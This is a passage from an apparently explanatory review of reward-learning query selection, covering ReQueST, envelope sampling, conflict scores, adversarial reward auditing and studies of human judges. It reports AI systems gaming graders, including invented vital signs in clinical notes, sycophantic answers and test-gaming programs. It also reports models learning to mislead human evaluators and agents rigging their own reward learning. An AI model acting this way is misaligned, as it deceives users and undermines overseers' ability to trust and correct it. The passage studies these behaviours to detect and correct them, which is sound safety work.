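| Worst-case gain | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 0 |

A query with a low score can still be asked. Nothing else in this example affects the robot's path, so maximum regret would still pick Query F at a belief of 0.1%. In a realistic task, Query F would compete with queries about many other disagreements between more plausible rewards.

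When the learner's belief is zero, as with Query C, none of these measures gives it a reason to ask. The tilted path still has the highest predicted reward, so a rule that selected queries by predicted reward would show that path to the owner.

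## Querying the behaviour that the reward model rates highest

Querying the behaviour that the reward model rates highest can expose an exploit even when the learner has no uncertainty about the reward. Querying samples from the current policy has a similar effect, but searching directly for behaviour that the reward model rates highly can find an exploit before the policy reaches it.

### ReQueST

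Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built such a search. Their method, ReQueST, constructs behaviour for its queries instead of picking from recordings:

1. The learner explores the environment at random, with no human involved, and trains a model of it. This model predicts what follows from each action and estimates how likely any trajectory is.
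2. For each of four acquisition functions, an optimiser constructs a trajectory with a high score.
3. The human labels every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. An ensemble of four neural networks retrains on all the labels so far. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the human is satisfied with the reward model.
5. An agent plans its actions using the learned reward and the environment model.

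Each label stands for a fixed reward, and the predicted reward of a step is the average over the three labels, weighted by the probabilities that the ensemble gives them. The four acquisition functions favour different trajectories:

| Acquisition function | Favoured trajectory | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The one on which the networks disagree most | To get answers that are likely to change the predictions |
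| High reward | The one with the highest predicted reward | To find behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Low reward | The one with the lowest predicted reward | To add examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data seldom contain |
| Novelty | The one least like those already labelled | To cover more ground while the uncertainty estimates are still poor |

An optimiser that can construct anything may construct nonsense, which no human could label. ReQueST therefore adds a realism penalty and maximises

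a(τ) + k log p(τ)

where a(τ) is the acquisition function's score for trajectory τ, p(τ) is its probability under the environment model, and k sets how much realism counts. With k = 1, a trajectory loses 6.9 points against one that is a thousand times more likely. Exploits are often unusual behaviour, so a heavy penalty can steer the search away from them. The best setting differed between tasks. In a car-racing game, trajectories built without the constraint were hard to interpret, and ReQueST worked best when it kept to trajectories that the environment model considered possible. In a navigation task it worked only with k = 0.

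The human also decides when to stop, by checking that the high-reward queries show good behaviour, the low-reward queries show unsafe behaviour, and the uncertainty queries are hard for the human to judge too. The queries can fail this check even when the ensemble's disagreement is low, so the check is safer than a stopping rule based on entropy alone.

### An overrated corner

The navigation task takes place on a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, with the goal above and to its right. The first labels came from a few demonstrations, in which most positions were neutral and the last few, inside the goal, were good. The reward model extrapolated from these labels that going even further up and to the right would also be good. The feeding robot made much the same mistake when it pushed the spoon past the patient's mouth.

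The first high-reward queries landed in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled that corner neutral, and later high-reward queries moved into the goal. The uncertainty queries gathered around the edges of the goal and the trap, where the networks disagreed most, and helped the reward model learn the two shapes.

For the test, Reddy and colleagues started the agent in the upper right corner, so that it had to get round the trap to reach the goal. They compared ReQueST with two learners that queried only behaviour from the training environment. One moved at random, and the other followed the learned reward, which amounts to current-policy sampling. Neither reached the goal in the test. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe positions, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered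 the trap. The reward model's false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe positions that it classified as good, also fell to a low level.

This is the clearest demonstration that a query can remove an exploit before any policy has used it, but the task was designed to favour synthesised queries. In training, agents started in the lower left and rarely came near the trap. When the test also started there, ReQueST matched the other learners or did worse. Queries about random positions across the whole square also worked, though they took longer. Much of the advantage therefore came from the wider pool of queries.

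The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the high-reward queries. The test of false positives used all four query types together. Reddy and colleagues did drop one type at a time, but they measured the reward model's accuracy on positions sampled evenly from the square. That accuracy fell when they dropped the uncertainty queries, but not when they dropped any one of the other types.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how exploitable a reward model is. If the overrated corner covered 2% of the square, leaving it uncorrected would lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, yet an agent that maximised the reward could go directly to that corner. But the novelty queries also went to the corners and may have corrected the error without the high-reward queries, so the result is not evidence in favour of the high-reward queries either. Each experiment used a simulated user and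 three random seeds.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model, and 10 hours rating clips that this model generated. They first rated 500 clips of random movement, then 100 clips with a high predicted reward and 100 with a low one, but no clips chosen for uncertainty.

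The agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. People can evidently judge synthesised clips, and training a usable reward model does not always require uncertainty queries. But Rahtz and colleagues do not report how well the agent would have done without the high-reward clips. Their agent also planned by choosing the best of 128 random trajectories, a weak form of optimisation that might miss exploits a stronger optimiser would find.

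### Which outputs should the experts see?

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a related problem for language models, in which a project has a cheap automatic grader, a small budget of expert labels, and one opportunity to correct the grader before training a policy against it. The usual choice, which they call on-policy sampling, is to label outputs from the starting model.

They measure the damage from a poor choice as regret, the gap between the policy trained on the corrected grader and the one that training on the true reward would give. With λ for the weight of the KL penalty, as before, they prove that

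regret ≤ (1 / 2λ) × coverage factor × remaining error

The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the true reward and the corrected grader's score, measured on the kind of outputs that the experts labelled. It is a variance because overrating every output by the same amount does no harm. The coverage factor is based on the probability that a trained policy produces an output, divided by the probability that a query shows it. The factor is the largest value of this ratio across all outputs and across the policies trained on the corrected grader, the true reward and every blend of the two. It is large when training can lead to outputs that the queries seldom included.

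In the earlier example, one response in a thousand had an overrated feature, and training raised its share to 96%. Suppose the feature is in fact worthless. The policy could then end up producing it 96% of the time, if the labels miss the error, or 0.1% of the time, if they correct it. The queries have to cover both outcomes:

| Source of the queries | Queries that show the feature | Coverage factor |
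|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 957 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected grader | 96% | 23 |
| Half from each | 48% | 2 |

Drawing all queries from the trained policy is not ideal, because only 4% of them contain the ordinary responses that a corrected policy would nearly always give.

In practice, nobody knows the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that it lies within some fixed distance of the grader's scores, and consider the policy that each such reward would produce. Their method, envelope sampling, queries each output in proportion to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. They prove that this minimises the worst-case coverage factor. In the example, with only two outcomes to allow for, about 49% of the queries would show the feature.

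To draw from the envelope, they first train a policy on the uncorrected grader. They then sample outputs from this policy and keep each one with a probability proportional to

weight = 1 / (s + (1 − s) e^(−σ/λ))

where s is the policy's probability of producing that output and σ is how far the output's score might be wrong. The weight is close to 1 for an output that the policy almost always produces and approaches e^(σ/λ) for a very rare one, or 148 if σ = 1 and λ = 0.2. The queries therefore come mainly from where optimisation leads, with extra weight on what the optimised policy considers rare.

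The rule assumes that any score could be off by up to σ. It does not use the learner's uncertainty, so it needs no ensemble or belief to update. It would therefore query the tilted path in Query C, because the policy takes that path.

### Finding rare bad outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple setup to work out how many labels each kind of sampling needs. It has one good output and K bad ones, all of which the grader overrates. The starting model produces one of the bad outputs with probability ε. Each label corrects only the score of the labelled output.

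Finding every bad output by random sampling is the same problem as collecting a full set of cards from random packets. With 20 bad outputs, even an ideal source that shows only bad outputs, each equally often, needs about 72 labels on average to cover them all. An envelope that gives all 21 outputs an equal chance needs about 76. If the starting model produces a bad output once in a thousand samples, it needs about 72,000. In general, with K bad outputs, the envelope needs on the order of K log K labels, and no source can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The starting model needs about 1/ε times as many, where ε is its probability of producing a bad output.

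The model is pessimistic because a real reward model can generalise from one labelled exploit to others like it. But the model also favours the envelope, because it leaves out harmless rare outputs, which the rule cannot tell from harmful ones until somebody labels them. In simulations with four bad outputs that the grader overrated by different amounts, the envelope removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, but took 64 labels when there were 13 good outputs.

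### Eight notes and 256 answers

The clinical notes experiment used only eight labelled notes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, took the place of the physicians and judged the notes. A second model then rewrote the grader's instructions based on those judgements. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained the note writer against each corrected grader and had it write notes for 16 new consultations. These are the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs:

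| | Before training | Eight base-model notes | Eight envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, judged by GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, scored by the original grader | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The difference in invented vital signs is 18.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 40.6, so its direction is much more certain than its size. An earlier version of the experiment, with different models and a single run, gave a similar result, with 17.4% after base-model queries and 0.2% after envelope queries.

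In one consultation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. One of the eight envelope notes listed a full set of readings instead, and the original grader gave it full marks.

In one run, the base-model notes also led to instructions against inventing readings, but a false claim generally only limited that section to one point out of two. The instructions based on envelope notes gave zero for any invented set of readings. A query can therefore expose an error but produce too weak a correction, and optimisation then continues to exploit what remains.

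The second experiment tested flattery. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the effect of training exactly. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected grader raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the grader with 256 labels on base-model answers still left the error rate above 33%, while using the same number of labels on envelope answers reduced it to 2.1%.

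Queries drawn from the base model showed a correct answer 97% of the time, while half of those drawn from the envelope showed a wrong one. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

Much of this benefit comes from just labelling the optimised policy's outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested this approach without the extra weight on rare outputs. After 64 updates on the clinical task, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for base-model queries. In the flattery test, 256 labels on the optimised policy's answers reduced the error rate to 4.8%. The envelope did better there, but most of the improvement over base-model queries did not depend on its weighting.

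### When one exploit hides another

The extra weight matters more when several exploits differ in strength. In one set of simulations, the grader gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, although the true score of each was −1. Good outputs scored 0. Suppose the starting model produces each bad output 0.25% of the time and λ = 0.5. The next table shows what an optimised policy would produce if the experts labelled only its most frequent exploit after each round.

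| Exploits corrected so far | Scored 8 | Scored 5 | Scored 3 | Scored 1.5 | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| One | under 0.01% | 96% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two | 0.02% | 0.02% | 49% | 2% | 48% |
| Three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 5% | 95% |

The optimised policy mostly shows the strongest exploit, so the experts see the second only after they have corrected the first and the policy has trained again. Repeated rounds would find all four, but would need a training run for each. In the simulations, which allowed only one round, even 64 labels from the optimised policy repaired only one exploit and left most of the regret. Drawing half the labels from the starting model did not help, because the weaker exploits were rare there too. The envelope removed nearly all the regret with the same number of labels.

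High-reward queries also miss the opposite error, in which the grader underrates a common kind of good answer. Optimisation then drives the policy away from such answers, so the experts never see them. Samples from the starting model would reveal this error, and so would the envelope, because its extra weight restores outputs that the optimised policy no longer produces.

The envelope's guarantees depend on the true reward lying within the chosen distance of the grader's scores, which nobody can verify. In the simulations, the researchers set that distance using the true reward. The method also requires a policy already trained on the faulty grader, and its sampling step can be slow. The expected number of samples drawn for each one kept ranged from about 1 to more than 10⁴⁵ in the simulations. For the clinical notes, the researchers avoided slow sampling by aiming to keep 80% of samples,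 but this made the envelope very similar to the optimised policy.

### Conflict with the starting model

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for trouble without training a policy first. They sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model and compare how highly the reward model scores each one with how likely the starting model was to write it:

conflict = | standardised reward − standardised log-probability |

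Standardising puts both quantities on the same scale, as the number of standard deviations from the average for that prompt. Training will make an unlikely response more common if the reward model scores it highly, so a high conflict score can warn of an exploit. The conflict score is also high when the reward model gives a likely response a low score, so it can catch underrated behaviour. The method sends a prompt for labelling when the average conflict score of its responses is above a threshold and the reward model and the starting model rank those responses differently.

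Liu and colleagues tested labelling high-conflict responses on a safety task and a helpfulness task, using reward models deliberately trained on incomplete data. On the helpfulness task, the gold reward was −2.32 without extra labels, 1.03 with labels on randomly chosen responses and 3.36 with the same number of labels on high-conflict responses. The safety task gave the same ranking. Stricter thresholds selected fewer responses and still gave better results. Language models supplied all the labels. The experiments measured average reward and did not count the remaining exploits.

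Averaging may cause the method to miss rare exploits. Suppose that one of eight responses to a prompt has both a much higher reward and a much lower probability than the other seven, which are all alike. That response's conflict score is 5.3, but the average for the prompt is only 1.3, below the thresholds of 1.4 to 1.6 used in the safety experiments. A rule that ranked individual responses would send this one to a human.

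### Training one model to find exploits and another to detect them

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead trains a model to find low-quality responses that a reward model scores highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. The paper acknowledges that, because the method relies on an ensemble to recognise such responses, it may miss those that every member overrates.

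*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a trained detector. One language model, the hacker, learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the auditor, learns to use the reward model's internal activity to tell the hacker's exploits from genuinely good responses. The hacker also earns reward for escaping detection. Ordinary policy training then multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the auditor flags a likely exploit.

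These are the results for one of the three language models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training method | Flattering answers | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of an ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* | 47.6% | 36.4% |
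| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward reduced by the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of disagreement-based detection to biases that the reward models share because of their training data. They also found that the score alone could not separate good responses from exploits. In a set of 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.02. The auditor estimated the probability of being genuine at 0.89 on average for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits.

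No human judges the hacker's responses during this training. The auditor learns from responses that score higher than the one people preferred, particularly those that differ from the rejected response in a different way than the preferred one does. It may therefore miss an exploit that resembles what people preferred, and Beigi and colleagues note that flaws in the human comparisons may need a different remedy. An auditor trained on flattery or length was little better than chance at detecting programs written to game their tests. An auditor could still help choose which high-scoring responses to show a human, but Beigi and colleagues did not test this.

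### What a mixed query budget buys

Scoring a response with the reward model takes little compute, so a learner can search through many responses before it asks a human about any. If one response in a thousand has an overrated feature, about ten in 10,000 will have it, and sorting by score brings them to the top unless a stronger exploit outranks them. The learner can then find the overrated feature with a few high-reward queries, whereas random sampling would need thousands of labels.

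Those few queries leave most of the budget for reducing uncertainty. A learner with 30 queries that reserves three for the highest-scoring behaviour still has 27 for ordinary disagreements, and the last few of those usually add the least information. The reserved queries cover shared errors, which information gain and disagreement both rank last. The learner still needs the other queries, because asking only about the highest-scoring behaviour would reveal little about the boundary between good and bad behaviour, or about good behaviour that the reward model scores too low. When the reward model is right, the high-reward queries mostly confirm its predictions. The learner should also repeat them as training continues, because correcting one exploit can leave another with the highest score.

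As with fresh comparisons from the current policy, the exploit should appear on only one side of a high-reward query. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes this likely by comparing behaviour from the policy trained on the current reward with behaviour from a separate reference policy. The method learns a correction to a hand-written reward. When an answer contradicts the original reward, it tends to lower the score of the rejected behaviour rather than raise the score of the chosen one. On a set of tasks known for reward exploitation, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good policies.

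Their full algorithm also mixes its queries. It normally compares the trained policy with the reference policy, but if another pair of policies that could still be optimal differs by much more, it can query that pair instead. Exploration is therefore an exception to its default of high-reward queries, which is the reverse of adding a few high-reward queries to an entropy-reducing learner.

The best way to split a fixed budget is still unknown, since none of these studies varied the shares and counted the exploits that survived. It probably depends on the stage of training. Early on, the highest-scoring behaviour may be an arbitrary extrapolation, as in the navigation task, and a few labels can correct it. Later, after the obvious errors have gone, the highest-scoring behaviour is more likely either to be good or only to look good to the people who label it.

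## Whether the human's answer gives the exploit away

A query that shows someone an exploit helps only if that person marks it down. Information gain accounts for this to some extent, because it ranks a query partly by how confidently the learner expects the human to answer. But it relies on the learner's model of how people answer, and that model tends to be wrong where exploits occur.

### Questions that people find easy

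Suppose a robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the one its owner wants. As Bıyık and colleagues point out, if the robot selects questions only to halve the possibilities, it may ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody could tell apart. A choice between 2 and 8 also divides the range at 5, and the owner can answer it. Information gain is higher for the second question because it subtracts the owner's expected uncertainty about the answer.

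In simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early queries, and slightly fewer than random choice. Adding an "about equal" option reduced the errors further. Participants in the user study found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005), and on the two simulated tasks they reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart.

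The user study measured how easy the questions felt, not how often people answered correctly, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. The researchers could count errors in the simulations, but the simulated users chose answers using the same formula that the query-selection rule assumes. Bıyık and colleagues list this formula's accuracy as a limitation.

Under the formula, a choice is hard only when the two options have nearly equal rewards, but people also struggle when they cannot see what matters. In a separate study of volume-removal queries, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) quote a participant who found it tricky to work out what the questions were about and wanted the system to point out which path avoided collisions better.

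### Exploits that look like good work

The invented blood pressure reading is hard to judge for this reason, because a physician without the transcript sees only a fuller note.

Suppose the learner considers two rewards equally likely, one for completeness alone and one that puts accuracy first. Query G asks a physician to choose between an accurate note and a fuller one with an invented reading. A physician who cares only about completeness picks the fuller note 95% of the time. One who puts accuracy first picks it 5% of the time after noticing the invention and 95% of the time otherwise. If the learner's response model includes the chance of noticing, the information gain is:

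| Chance that the physician notices | Chance of choosing the fuller note if accuracy comes first | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 90% | 14% | 0.56 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 10% | 86% | 0.02 bits |

The query-selection rule ranks an exploit lower the more it looks like honest work. But policy training favours such exploits, because an exploit that people overlook keeps its high score.

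A defender of the rule can reply that asking would achieve little, because at a 10% chance of noticing, the physician's answer gives almost no information about which reward is right, and the time is better spent elsewhere. Bad answers to close comparisons can also do a lot of damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the largest score differences left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing those of the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is worse than answering at random.

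The reply is right about a quick look at the note. That doesn't mean the learner should drop the question, because somebody could give the physician the transcript.

### Longer review, tools and experts

In the table, raising the chance of noticing from 10% to 90% makes the answer about 30 times as informative. Reading the transcript therefore yields more information per minute than a quick look if it takes less than 30 times as long. The learner can choose between them if the designer lists the quick look and the full review as separate queries with separate penalties. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 bits, the quick look is not worth requesting, but the full review yields 0.26 bits after subtracting its penalty. This works only while the learner still assigns a non-negligible probability to the accuracy reward, and someone has to estimate how often reviewers would notice a flaw that nobody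 may have thought of.

Information sometimes makes up for a judge's lack of ability. *ContextRL* (2026) gave AI judges wrong responses that had previously passed as correct with high confidence. The judges caught more of these responses when given more reference material, and the gap between the 32-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter models narrowed.

Even experts can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors overall, including 55% of those that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). If an expert notices a problem but leaves the rating unchanged, the learner receives no correction.

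### Noise that the learner expects

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an early warning about noisy answers. Its queries ask a designer to choose between reward functions instead of behaviours. In its example, Alice is building an assistant that buys flights, and she forgets to penalise overnight ones because the assistant never wrongly chose one in training. A query then reveals the missing preference by asking her to choose between a reward function that would make the assistant buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight.

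They select queries by information gain and warn that its first term, H(y), "selects for query-dependent noise in user answers" when used alone. Noise is query-dependent when some questions get more random answers than others. If every question were equally noisy, the second term would be the same for all of them, and H(y) would rank them as the full formula does. When the noise varies, H(y) alone overrates noisier questions, like Query B in the plate-fetching example, and subtracting the second term corrects this.

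But the learner computes the second term from its own response model, so it corrects only for noise that the model predicts. Mindermann and colleagues mention a kind that their model would miss. When two rewards lead to behaviours that differ in many ways, some favouring each reward, a person may find the choice hard even if one is better overall. They address this by asking the designer to set only a few weights at a time. The simulated designers in their experiments answered exactly as the response model predicted, so the results do not show the effect of errors the model does not predict.

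### How a wrong answer entrenches an exploit

Suppose the learner assumes that physicians always notice invented readings, when in fact they notice one in ten. It expects to gain 0.71 bits of information from Query G, so it asks that query early. A physician who puts accuracy first still picks the fuller note 86% of the time, and this answer lowers the learner's belief in the accuracy reward from 50% to 5%. A second such answer lowers it to 0.3%. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the learner then stops asking. If the two answers are independent, such a physician gives both 74% of the time.

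The learner now has a human's approval for the exploit and no reason to ask about it again. Two correct answers would restore its belief to 50%, but the expected gain from another query is only 0.01 bits. If the learner had accounted for how rarely physicians notice the exploit, the first answer would have lowered its belief only from 50% to 47.5%.

The Bradley-Terry formula always gives the better option more than a 50% chance of being chosen, so a learner that uses it treats errors as occasional slips that average out. If people choose the worse option more than half the time, the learner infers that they prefer it, and more answers from the same kind of judge make the learner more certain of this mistake.

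The harm from a wrong model of how people respond depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. This second result may not apply to exploits, because policy training acts somewhat like an adversary by favouring behaviour that people wrongly approve of.

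*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always assumed a noisy but far-sighted person. The wrong assumption impaired learning much more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead to notice. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Physicians who never see the transcript cause the same kind of mistake.

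### Judges who approve wrong answers

The best-known evidence that training can make people worse judges comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people approved outputs that were wrong:

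| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the stories, people rejected most wrong answers before training and approved most of them afterwards, so collecting more judgements would have reinforced the error. They often approved wrong answers with full confidence, persuaded by invented statistics or selective quotations.

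The students could write and run their own tests, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The code was also harder to read, so the students depended more on tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories at all. The policy could therefore learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. In a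 reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the reward model, arguing that people with limited time cannot check long documents either.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models by default. It has less effect on the finding that matters for queries, that people approved wrong answers more often once a policy had learned to make them persuasive. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their corrected experiment also supports giving judges and reward models the source material, since a physician without the transcript is in much the same position as the reward model without the story.

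### Approval without accuracy

Newer studies of flattery find a milder form of the same problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with it. In a separate test where a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings of the ordinary and flattering versions did not differ significantly. The study shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that people overlook errors in front of them, because participants had not seen the test.

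In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the quality of flattering responses about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

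How much human judges favour flattery depends on the topic and on whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This variation makes the bias harder to allow for in a response model, because judges who are reliable on most questions may be unreliable on the few that a policy learns to exploit.

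People may sometimes have no stable preference for a query to reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and justify their choices, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of these cases they did not report the swap, and many praised the response they had rejected. The original choices may still have been sound, but asking people to explain their choices is evidently a weak check on them.

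AI judges have similar problems. When Wu put light social pressure on 13 language models to change a choice they had just made, the typical model did so 91% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the exploit the policy found seemed to rely on the evaluator's tendency to answer "yes".

### Wanting information and wanting a particular answer

Even when its questions go wrong, an entropy-reducing learner has no stake in the answer. If its response model is correct, it also cannot expect to move its belief in a chosen direction. Averaged over the possible answers, the belief after a query equals the belief before it:

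sum over answers y of P(y) × P(θ | y) = sum over answers y of P(y | θ) × P(θ) = P(θ)

This property is often called conservation of expected evidence. In Query G, a learner that knows physicians notice one invention in ten expects the fuller note to win 90.5% of the time, which would lower its belief in the accuracy reward to 47.5%. The other 9.5% of the time, the belief would rise to 74%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as before the query. The learner can expect the answer to make it more certain, but not to shift its belief towards either reward on average.

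If the learner's response model is wrong, its average belief after the answer equals its belief beforehand only under that model. Suppose the learner assumes that physicians always notice, when in fact they seldom do. Someone who knew this would expect the learner's belief to fall from 50% to about 14%. Whoever chose the questions could use this to push the learned reward in a direction that suited them.

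Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that have a reason to do so, because they earn the reward they are still learning. They define two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever the agent does.
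- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the process by asking the mother. If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence it, since the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents disagree.

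Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid version of this problem. When the parents disagreed, the agent walked to the mother to ask her, although it could already predict her answer, and this reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. If the agent didn't ask, the learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so the agent expected 4.9 from going straight for the banker's money. By the parents' standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. The agent avoided asking because the answer would have lowered its expected reward, whereas an entropy-reducing learner leaves a question unasked because it expects to learn nothing.

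In ordinary reward learning, the acquisition function does not include the policy's reward, so questions are not chosen to raise it. An agent that both chose the questions and earned the resulting reward would have an incentive to choose them that way. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. They propose defining the reward by the answers people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. If that default were the starting model, comparisons would again be drawn from the starting model's samples, where exploits seldom appear.

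## What experiments on language models have measured

Most experiments on choosing comparisons for language models use a larger reward model or another language model as the judge, so they reveal little about exploits that fool people. They can still test the candidate pool and the selection rule. They can show over-optimisation only if the researchers also optimise hard against the reward model trained on the chosen comparisons.

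### How big a difference to ask about

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose pairs by Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. They apply it to the last layer of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features. If x is the difference between two responses' features and p is the predicted chance that the first one wins, the pair contributes

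information = x xᵀ p(1 − p)

Each comparison has a matrix with one entry for every pair of features. D-optimal design picks the batch of comparisons whose matrices have the sum with the largest determinant. A larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights, and near-copies of the same comparison increase it less than comparisons that vary in other features. If the belief about the weights is roughly Gaussian, its entropy depends on this determinant, so a version of the rule that also counts past comparisons approximates maximising expected information gain.

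The first part of the formula is large when the responses are very different, and the second when the model can't predict the winner. With a single feature of weight 1, x is also the score gap, and the information is x²p(1 − p):

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.005 |

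Comparisons are most informative when the reward gap between the two responses is moderate. Shen and colleagues compare a large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about either player. But the gap is also large when the reward model scores an exploit 10 points above the other response, and that comparison offers about a hundredth of the peak information.

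Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the learner chose from pairs of pre-generated responses to 500 prompts, and an existing reward model, the gold model, supplied the preference labels. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked new responses most accurately and varied least between runs. They also did best when the learned reward model picked one response out of 500 and the gold model scored it. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results of both rules further. The study did not train a policy.

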